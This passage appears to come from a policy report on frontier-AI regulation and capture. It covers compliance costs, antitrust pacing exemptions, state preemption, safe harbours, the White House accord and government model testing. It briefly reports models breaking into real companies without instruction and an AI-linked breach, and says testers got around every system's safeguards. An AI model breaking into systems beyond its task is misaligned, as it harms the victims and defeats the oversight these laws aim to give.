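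Victims and other outsiders can also supply information that a developer lacks or would rather withhold. California already lets the public report critical safety incidents, but the state must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. The form asks why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use of a model, which a victim may be unable to know. A simpler form could ask what happened, when, and what evidence suggests an AI agent was involved. Officials could then compare victims' reports with developers' and ask about any incident that only victims reported.

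If the victim noticed an attack, as Hugging Face did, this would catch a developer that stayed silent about it. It would not have helped with the Medicare breach, which Kwon agreed Services Australia might never have discovered without OpenAI's email.

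## Do safety rules protect large developers from smaller rivals?

Large AI developers are often accused of wanting strict safety rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that companies seeking both new regulation and relief from antitrust law were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving a personal opinion.

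OpenAI has endorsed the main premise of the accusation that safety rules protect large developers from smaller rivals. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, it wrote of compliance costs: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalls the letter in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* because OpenAI has since asked California for stricter rules.

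There is also evidence from privacy law. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied how more than 27,000 websites used outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, when the European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation in 2018. Within a week, websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The effect faded by the end of 2018. But unlike the American frontier-AI laws, the privacy regulation covers companies of almost every size.

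### What a fixed cost does

Suppose complying with a safety law costs every developer, large or small, $5 million a year for the staff and lawyers who write its framework and assess its risks.

| Developer's annual revenue | $5 million as a share of revenue | SB 53's heavier duties, if it trains a model above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.05% | Apply |
| $500 million | 1% | Begin just above this revenue |
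| $20 million | 25% | Do not apply |

If the law covered all three developers, the burden on the smallest would be 500 times as heavy, relative to revenue, as the burden on the largest. SB 53 avoids this by exempting the smallest from everything except incident reporting. Even that duty applies only to developers of large models, which few companies that small could train.

Training a model that large costs far more than $5 million. If a developer rents chips at $2 an hour, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A $5 million compliance cost would add less than 4% to that. A start-up that has raised enough money to train such a model could probably find another $5 million.

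This reply is weaker in Europe, where the threshold is a tenth as high. On the same assumptions, a model at the European threshold costs about $14 million to train, and $5 million is more than a third of that. The European Code makes some allowance for small companies, but they depend on such allowances much more than small American companies do.

A company near California's $500 million revenue line has some reason to hold back sales or postpone a large training run, because crossing the line adds a $5 million compliance cost. If its profit margin is 10% before that cost, it earns $50 million at the line but only about $45 million just above it, and it must reach $550 million in revenue to earn $50 million again. A company that doubles its revenue every year would hardly notice the difference, but one that is growing slowly might. The slower company might also prefer to sell itself to a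 larger developer that already has a compliance department.

A threshold can also come to cover companies that legislators did not intend to regulate. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. SB 53 goes partway towards his proposal to regulate companies instead of models, because its heavier duties do not apply to a company with modest revenue, however cheap computing becomes. This exemption leaves a gap in safety, since it would also apply to a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell.

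### What compliance really costs

The $5 million is an assumption, and good estimates for frontier-AI laws are scarce. The best-known argument about the cost of AI regulation concerns a different part of the EU's AI Act, its rules for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with one partly funded by technology companies, estimated that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and that a firm with €10 million in turnover might pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system.

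The think tank had based its figures on a study for the European Commission. CEPS, a research institute that had worked on the study, replied that the think tank had misused it. It said that the largest cost was setting up a quality-management system, which many companies already had, and that most AI systems would not count as high-risk. The two organisations used the same cost figures and disagreed mainly about how many companies would have to pay those costs.

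The most concrete figure for frontier developers is OpenAI's spending on searching its records for incidents, which is more than $180 million a year. That would be at least 36% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million revenue threshold, but a smaller company would have far fewer records to search. A cost that grows with use does not put small companies at much of a disadvantage, so a large compliance bill is weak evidence of a barrier unless we know how much of it is fixed.

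OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and trade associations to which Google and Meta belong opposed SB 53. If safety rules protected the largest developers from smaller rivals, those companies might be expected to lobby for them. Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 2024, and competition came up in only three of the 17 interviews. That is weak evidence, because most of the experts worked in research or advocacy, and start-up founders might have raised competition more often. The lobbying record is stronger evidence, but it covers particular bills, and a company's interests can change.

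### What OpenAI asked of California

On 21 August 2026, a month after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, its global affairs team asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had lobbied against a year earlier. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or reading confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

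Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements would push costs onto independent developers and "smaller upstarts", and could create a "moat" around companies like OpenAI. His criticism carries some weight because a monitoring requirement might well bring his own company customers. But he also thought the protections might be necessary.

The effect on start-ups depends on whom the new duties would cover. If California added them to the existing duties of large developers, start-ups would be exempt, and Kimura's concern would become serious only if legislators later extended the rule. The law would immediately affect OpenAI's large rivals. OpenAI says that its own improvements have already brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", so the law would require competitors to make improvements that OpenAI had already begun, and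 OpenAI could profit from the increase in their costs.

The rule would also be sensible, because it would end the advantage that SB 53 gives to developers that don't look for incidents. The public can benefit even if OpenAI has a commercial reason to want the rule. A requirement would be more suspicious if it prescribed the tools or methods that OpenAI already uses.

### OpenAI and Chinese models

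A ban would affect competition far more directly than a compliance cost. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best at a much lower price, and let anyone download it. Two months later, in a submission to the White House, OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-controlled. It proposed a ban, across a group of closely allied countries, on Chinese equipment and on Chinese models that violated users' privacy or created security risks. A spokesperson later told TechCrunch that OpenAI did not want to restrict people's use of models like DeepSeek's, and that it wanted to make it easier for other countries to buy American chips if their data centres avoided risky Chinese technology.

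Sending data to a server in China poses a real privacy risk, but that risk mostly disappears when an American company downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers. A downloaded model might still have weak safeguards or hidden flaws, but models from any country could be tested for these. A ban that covered both uses would protect OpenAI's prices more than its customers' privacy.

Companies on both sides of disputes over safety rules have money at stake. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, describes a lobbying battle in which Amodei supports strict controls on chip exports to China and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes them. The controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and cost Nvidia sales. Legislators can't tell from these commercial interests whether the controls make anyone safer.

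### The proposal to slow down together

The sharpest dispute about competition began with Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, the plan also called for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked development, and for those countries' governments to seek cooperation with authoritarian states.

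American antitrust law makes an agreement among the companies risky. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a joint promise to slow down as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, and that existing protections for joint research only partly cover such a promise. Amodei therefore suggested "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for weeks and needed no waiver. Several antitrust experts made a similar point to Reuters, noting that American authorities had already said competitors may share cybersecurity information.

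Both positions could be correct, because warning a competitor about an attack is very different from agreeing with it to delay a product. Companies can probably already warn competitors about attacks. Even so, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of an investigation may deter developers from clearly beneficial cooperation.

AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption quickly drew objections. Townhall quoted David Sacks as writing, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which describes the exemption as broad. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed a way to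 hold safety talks without an exemption.

Their suspicion has a sound economic basis. In a race, each developer must spend heavily on its next model or lose customers to a rival. If the leading developers all agree to wait, each can keep selling its current model and save that money, while customers wait longer for a better one.

Amodei had already answered part of this charge in a post on X about an earlier open letter on pacing, signed by more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies. Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would slow only the very best models, which he said "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers". Townhall's estimate that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones supports him. If the leaders halved their pace and everyone else kept theirs, the gap would close in eight months, so the proposal would be a poor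 way for the leaders to protect their position.

Limiting the pace of frontier AI development would probably let smaller companies into the market, but it would make the large ones harder to displace. Some challengers progress partly by learning from the leaders' models, so they might slow down when the leaders do. A challenger that reached the frontier would also face the limit, so it could catch up with the leaders but not overtake them. Companies would then compete more on price, reputation and existing customer relationships, where an established company usually has the advantage.

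Anthropic has since slowed down at least once without an industry-wide agreement. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei disclosed in a second essay in November that the company had delayed training. A cartel member gains from holding back only if the others do too, so a delay that rivals don't have to match is some evidence of sincerity.

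Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, also used the word "cartel". In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he wrote that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them. He compared the plan to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 1975 decision to give three credit-rating agencies official status without publishing criteria that would let others qualify. The commission recognised a few more over the next twenty-five years, but mergers absorbed them, and at the end of that period there were still only three. His comparison applies more closely to evaluators such as METR than to developers. It supports publishing the criteria for qualifying as an evaluator, which Anthropic and OpenAI could accept without giving up the plan.

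### A bill that would permit joint delays

Congress was considering antitrust relief before Amodei asked for it. In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta proposed an exemption in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. On 23 July Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a similar bill, with Latta among the sponsors of a House version. Schiff's office, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), presented the legislation mainly as a defence against foreign companies that copy American models.

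The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law for companies of any size. Companies could share information and assistance on serious AI security risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI if they first notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division.

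According to an argument for the bill published in Just Security, commercial pressure leaves developers too little time to build safeguards, and uncertainty about antitrust law discourages them from solving the problem together. The bill also limits the exemption. An agreement's exclusive purpose must be to reduce the security risk, and no more than an insubstantial part of it may serve any other purpose. A company that relies on the exemption must prove this in court. The attorney general can seek to stop an agreement if the companies fail to do so, or if the agreement would probably increase security risks overall.

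But the limits are weaker for joint delays than for sharing information. The bill states that its information-sharing clause does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts. The clause on delays has no such exclusion, and it is not limited to the companies' own models. Suppose two developers and a cloud provider agreed not to host a rival's open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) because they thought it could help hackers. They could describe this as limiting the deployment of dangerous AI. A court might still find that they had a commercial purpose, but the bill does not clearly forbid the agreement.

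The rival might not learn why it had lost its host. The companies must notify the government but don't need its approval, and the government must keep the notice secret. Private parties could still sue over conduct that the exemption does not cover, but only if they found out about it. The head of a trade association, quoted by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026), said that the bill "does not excuse anticompetitive conduct". That claim is more convincing for information-sharing than for joint delays. Congress could fix most of the problem by applying the ban on boycotts to both clauses and letting companies limit only their own models.

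### What would harm open-weight developers

Open-weight developers are most at risk from badly designed rules because they cannot control a model after publishing it. Many safety rules would still treat open and closed developers alike. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests that open-weight models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI.

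| Rule | Can an open-weight developer comply? |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes |
| Test a model before releasing it | Yes, with some cost and delay |
| Monitor and secure a model during development | Yes, until release |
| Monitor how people use the released model | Usually not, when they run their own copies |
| Guarantee that safeguards stay in place | No, because users can remove them |
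| Answer for everything that modified copies do | No |

OpenAI's request to California concerns development, so it would not single out open-weight developers. A rule that bases required safeguards on test results might single them out. For example, a rule could require developers to monitor the users of any model with strong hacking skills. A closed developer would add the monitoring and keep selling the model, but an open-weight developer could not monitor its users and so could not publish the model at all.

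That might still be the right rule. Zvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed their added risks, but he thought this could change. Models have since broken into real companies without being told to, which makes his caution look wise. A restriction based on evidence of a model's capabilities would be much easier to defend than one aimed at open models in general.

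Developers also disagree about distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers of open models sometimes use it to catch up. According to the programmer Willison, Anthropic wants a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" but says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that Cohere and other supporters of open models also want legal action against misuse of distillation, but without restrictions on the models themselves. The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests, and much will depend on how the law defines misuse. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports a bill against such copying but warns that it needs changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research.

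Regulation is also not the main reason so few organisations reach the frontier. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, complains of a "permissioned frontier" that scientists can reach only by joining one of a handful of secretive laboratories. The high cost of computing and the laboratories' secrecy can restrict access in this way without any law. A university might need $140 million for a single training run even if SB 53 were repealed.

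### The accusation as a lobbying tool

Accusations of regulatory capture are now so routine that journalists can predict them. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected new accusations that Anthropic wanted "to lock in its own dominance". A company that opposes all rules can make this accusation against any proposal and appear to be defending start-ups instead of its own profits. The accusation also gives legislators a reason to distrust the companies that know most about the risk.

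The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047 would hurt start-ups, although the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The firm's one good argument was that start-ups build on open models and would suffer if large developers stopped releasing them. That was a reason to amend the bill's treatment of open models, but it did not show that a typical start-up would bear the bill's testing and audit costs.

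A company's statements from before a rule could have benefited it are useful evidence about its motives. The American Conservative notes, as part of its case against Amodei, that he has asked for testing and audits since 2023. Anthropic was then a much smaller company with little dominance to protect, so his record is better evidence of sincerity than of a scheme. OpenAI has been less consistent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but the company later opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53 before asking California to strengthen it. New evidence about the risk could explain the latest change, but so could the money OpenAI had by then spent on its own safeguards.

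Accusers can also show good faith by saying which rules they would accept. The Townhall column points out that an audit is a fixed cost, whereas liability for harm grows with what a product does and so weighs less on small firms. Liability is a real alternative, though a start-up with few assets could not pay for a catastrophe. Gomez told a Canadian investment summit that the risks are real and that governments and the public should decide how to deal with them, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

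Gomez also praised President Trump for opposing self-regulation. That same week, Trump was attacking the idea that AI needed guardrails at all, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Gomez wanted public rules instead of an industry agreement, while Trump at that point wanted neither. If their shared opposition defeats the waiver and no public rules follow, the companies that wanted no rules will get everything they asked for, but Gomez will get only half of what he wanted.

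## Can a weak safety rule be used to block stricter rules or lawsuits?

A company that expects some regulation may be able to influence which kind it gets by supporting a mild rule, then using it to block a stricter one or lawsuits. The mild rule might override the stricter one (preemption), allow companies that follow it to be treated as complying with the stricter one (deemed compliance), or shield them from liability (a safe harbour). Companies can also offer voluntary promises as a reason not to legislate at all.

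Each of these can serve the public, for instance by replacing many confusing rules with one clear one. A new rule blocks regulation rather than harmonising it if it is less strict than what it removes. Strictness has to be compared duty by duty, because a bill can be tough on audits and still abolish incident reporting. The comparison should also cover penalties, enforcement and any power to pass stricter rules later. This test does not show whether the stricter rule was a good idea. Someone who thinks California's law is useless could welcome a measure that fails the test, but should argue openly for less regulation rather than for consistency.

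### Preemption with nothing in return

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems. The bill contained no federal safety duties to replace those laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

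The main developers took different positions on preempting state laws. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI proposed relief from state laws for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government, and Google asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models. Amodei opposed the ten-year ban in the *New York Times*, calling it "far too blunt", but he also wrote that a federal transparency standard could supersede state laws. Such a standard might have passed the test in 2025 by matching every state law on frontier AI, but it would fall short of the audits Illinois has since required.

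President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where they conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast.

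A president cannot cancel a state law by order. Preemption requires a federal law that displaces the state law, and Congress has not passed one on frontier AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general federal ban on deceptive practices, so its preemption theory has some basis. But the theory would be hard to use against SB 53, since a duty to describe risks truthfully rarely conflicts with a ban on deceiving people. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the president lacks the authority to eliminate state AI laws, and EPIC has told the FTC that the agency lacks it too.

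The order may still have had an effect. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, which mainly concerned discrimination by automated systems. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the law with one based on notices to the public. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but Colorado's governor had doubted the law since signing it in 2024, so the state might have weakened it anyway.

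The House ban and the executive order both fail the strictness test, because neither replaces what it would remove.

### Preemption in exchange for federal duties

Later proposals offered stronger safety requirements. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The audit requirement was stricter than any state's, but a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

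In July, the two introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. It would block new state rules only on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. It would not affect generally applicable law, rules for companies that deploy AI, protections for minors or states' own purchasing. California's suit against OpenAI relies on general nuisance and unfair competition law, so suits of that kind would probably survive. The bill would therefore restrict state legislators more than it would restrict lawsuits.

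The FRONTIER Act might block parts of a Utah bill that State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, plans to reintroduce. The bill would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. The Act would bar states from imposing the first two duties. According to Keith, Fiefia complained that the preemption would last three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". Even a federal law that is stricter than every state law when it passes could, by its third year, be weaker than the state laws it blocks.

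Trahan's November revision would solve most of this problem by letting more protective state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

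A federal law that sets only a minimum standard generally leaves room for more protective state laws, but somebody must decide which law is more protective. Suppose the federal law required developers to report all serious incidents within 72 hours, while a state required reports within 24 hours but only if someone had been hurt. The state's deadline would be stricter, but its rule would cover fewer incidents. A developer could ask a court to strike down the state rule and might avoid complying with it while the case continued. Congress could prevent this by specifying that each duty must be compared separately.

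The industry's case for one national rule rests partly on cost. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, of which 131 passed in 2025, so it is very weak evidence of what three very similar frontier-safety laws would cost.

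A better argument is that rare, catastrophic risks cross state borders, so Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle them. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association agreed in November 2026 that Washington should oversee national and international risks, while states keep authority over how AI is used in areas they already oversee. Under that division, Congress would regulate the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers. The content of a federal law would then matter more, because states that gave up this field would have fewer protections of their own if the federal rule proved weak.

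CCIA seems to care about how strict the rules are as well as whether they are consistent. When the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, warned against "an overly restrictive approach". That concern would apply to a single national rule as much as to fifty different ones. It does not prove bad faith, since an excessively strict rule can do harm, but legislators should not assume that uniformity alone would satisfy the industry. Butler proposed that Congress find the strongest protections in state law and match them nationally, which would give companies one standard without weakening those protections.

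As of December 2026, no federal statute preempts state laws on frontier AI. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but their 56 Senate seats will be short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, and President Trump could veto what they pass. The state laws are likely to remain in force for some time, unless a court accepts one of the administration's legal arguments against them.

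### Deemed compliance

A legislature can also keep its own law but count compliance with another regime as compliance with it. OpenAI asked for this in an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, proposing that following either the European Code of Practice or a federal safety agreement count as complying with SB 53.

The public has an interest in avoiding duplicate requirements. If a developer must describe the same test results in five formats for five authorities, its safety staff will have less time for testing. A single demanding standard would also make it easier for outsiders to compare companies.

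The two substitutes in OpenAI's letter were very different. The Code contains detailed commitments and in some respects requires more than SB 53, particularly on outside evaluation. But it generally lets companies publish summaries of their frameworks, and only when needed, whereas SB 53 requires them to publish the framework itself. The Code also leaves enforcement to officials in Brussels. Replacing SB 53 with the Code would have given Californians stronger testing but weaker disclosure, so this half of the proposal fails a duty-by-duty test, though it isn't an obvious attempt to escape regulation.

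A federal agreement is a much weaker substitute. Such agreements are voluntary, and the letter didn't specify what one must contain. A company could agree to give officials early access to its models without having to publish anything. OpenAI had already made an agreement with the federal AI safety institute in 2024 and had announced that it would sign the Code. Under either option, it could probably have met California's requirements by doing what it had already agreed to do.

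SB 53 lets developers follow a federal standard in place of California's only for incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard must tell the office, and is then "deemed in compliance" only to the extent that it meets that standard. If it fails to, it also violates California's law, and the state can still seek a penalty.

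This builds the strictness test into the statute, but two weaknesses remain. The office has to judge what is "substantially equivalent", so a lenient official could approve a standard that omits an awkward category of incident. The federal rule also doesn't have to require developers to send reports to California, so the state might keep its power to punish a failure but lose the information that would reveal one.

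The proposed Illinois bill SB 3444 accepts much the same substitutes as OpenAI's letter, but it has no comparable safeguard and rewards compliance more.

### Protection from lawsuits

Someone injured by a careless company can usually sue it, and a jury decides whether the company took reasonable care. A safe harbour replaces some or all of that judgement with conditions set in advance. SB 3444 would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms", such as mass casualties, if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

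SB 3444 is clearly less strict than ordinary negligence law. A company is normally liable for harm caused by its carelessness, but under the bill a developer could avoid liability mainly by publishing documents and not being reckless. A developer that carelessly ignored a known flaw could therefore cause a disaster and owe the victims nothing, as long as it had published its protocol.

California's SB 813 began as a more serious attempt at the same bargain. Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 version would have let the attorney general approve private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to set safety standards and certify AI models that met them. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court.

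The idea resembles the private governance that Dean Ball proposed in 2025, and there are reasonable arguments for it. Juries know little about AI, and they reach verdicts years after the decisions at issue. A specialised private body could hire experts, update its standards quickly and tell developers in advance what reasonable care requires. The promise of legal protection would give companies a reason to accept a stricter private standard voluntarily.

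The bargain works only if the certifier requires at least as much safety as the threat of a lawsuit would have produced. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing a $500 million accident for which its developer would have to pay, an expected cost of $10 million. A $4 million safeguard that halves the risk reduces that cost by $5 million, so the developer will buy it. If a certificate blocks the lawsuit, the safeguard no longer saves the developer money, and the developer will buy it only if the certifier requires it. A certifier that wants the developer's business may choose not to, for the same reason that Gujarat's auditors underreported pollution. The attorney general's power to withdraw approval would have limited this, but he would first have had to discover that the certifier was lax.

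The 2025 version stalled in the Senate. When the bill returned in 2026, it proposed a state commission on AI standards and renamed the private bodies "independent verification organizations". Newsom signed the final version in September 2026. It appears to leave out the defence against lawsuits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes new California laws as creating "an AI auditor validation process", with no mention of protection for the companies audited. A law firm that advises such companies would have had good reason to mention a new defence, although the description was a passing remark in an article about something else.

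If the defence is gone, SB 813 doesn't take away anyone's right to sue, so it passes the test. It could still help developers in court, because a judge may let a company show that an approved organisation verified its model, and a jury may take this as evidence of reasonable care. Edelman found that judges came to trust employers' complaint procedures without a statute telling them to. But such evidence would protect developers less than the defence would have, because the victim can answer it by showing that the verification was poor.

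### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of control, under which each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

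Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a former official who negotiated national-security agreements with companies criticizes its wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. He notes that the companies say they "believe" each firm "should" adopt the controls. A government lawyer would strike out those words, he says, because nobody can prove that a company has broken them. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and set standards.

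The AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders might support a deception case against a company that breaks it. The text states that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A company that made this statement while planning to ignore it might be deceiving the public. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. But the accord has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and a vague promise would be hard to use in a deception case.

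| Subject | Strongest state requirement | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year from 2028 (Illinois) | Yes, but no stated frequency |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Not among the four layers |
| Incident reports to an authority | Within 72 hours (New York, from January 2027) | Not among the four layers |
| Independent board committee | None | Yes |
| Penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations (New York and Illinois) | None |

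The accord could do some good as an addition to state law. It calls for outside audits before Illinois requires them, and for a board committee that none of the three states requires. It also lets companies try out controls that legislators later make compulsory. On the day of the signing, Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, suggested that the industry's self-imposed rules might lead to some form of certification. But the accord would fall short on disclosure, incident reporting and penalties if it replaced state law.

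The accord does not claim to replace any law, and it says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The signatories and the administration have drawn different conclusions from it. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump told reporters that there was wide agreement on "self-regulation" and that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation (AP, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*).

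Politicians began using the accord as an alternative to legislation within hours. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that after the meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson resisted calls for regulation, committed to no bill, and praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review.

The same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board that could set enforceable standards, and required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, reportedly because the board would have too much power and because any federal standard must deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He did not rely on the accord, and he said he was working on a separate bill about catastrophic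 risk.

The accord also cannot explain why the Senate's main bipartisan negotiations failed. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had already stalled that morning, before anyone signed. Opponents of legislation could cite the accord, but there is no good evidence that it has changed a vote.

An earlier set of promises also failed to hold off legislation for long. In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden that were more detailed than Trump's accord. Congress passed no comprehensive law afterwards, but it might not have passed one without the commitments either. California, New York and Illinois all passed laws within three years, partly by making the companies' voluntary frameworks compulsory. By November 2026, Trahan was adding duties to the FRONTIER Act instead of deferring to Trump's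 accord. A voluntary promise could do more to block legislation if it came with federal preemption, because states couldn't act if companies broke the promise.

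## What can regulators, courts, employees and the public do to limit capture?

Even when a safety law survives lobbying and preemption, people outside the company need to be able to tell when the company has broken it. Officials can learn to test models themselves, judges can order a company to hand over evidence, employees can report what its documents leave out, and public-interest groups can watch the officials. Each safeguard removes a condition that favours capture, though any of them can fail.

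### Officials who can test a model themselves

An official who cannot test a model has to accept the developer's description of it. When OpenAI said it had no evidence of long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, its critics could point to tests by a public body, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) probably has the largest government team of this kind. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that AISI employed about 250 people in August 2025, around 90 of them in technical jobs. It can pay more than the normal civil-service rate and hire people of nearly any nationality. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI said its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. But no British law requires a developer to give AISI a model, so a company that disliked its findings could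 stop cooperating.

CAISI also depends on voluntary agreements, and its mission contains a conflict. In June 2025, the Commerce Department gave the centre its present name and told it both to test models for security risks and to guard American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation. Having to defend the industry abroad may make the centre hesitate to embarrass those companies at home.

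The European Union's AI Office has the legal powers that the other two lack, but fewer specialists. Its safety unit had 36 people when those powers took effect in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the number at just over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds. Forty people divided equally among ten developers would be four per developer, fewer than the six employees METR has at Anthropic alone.

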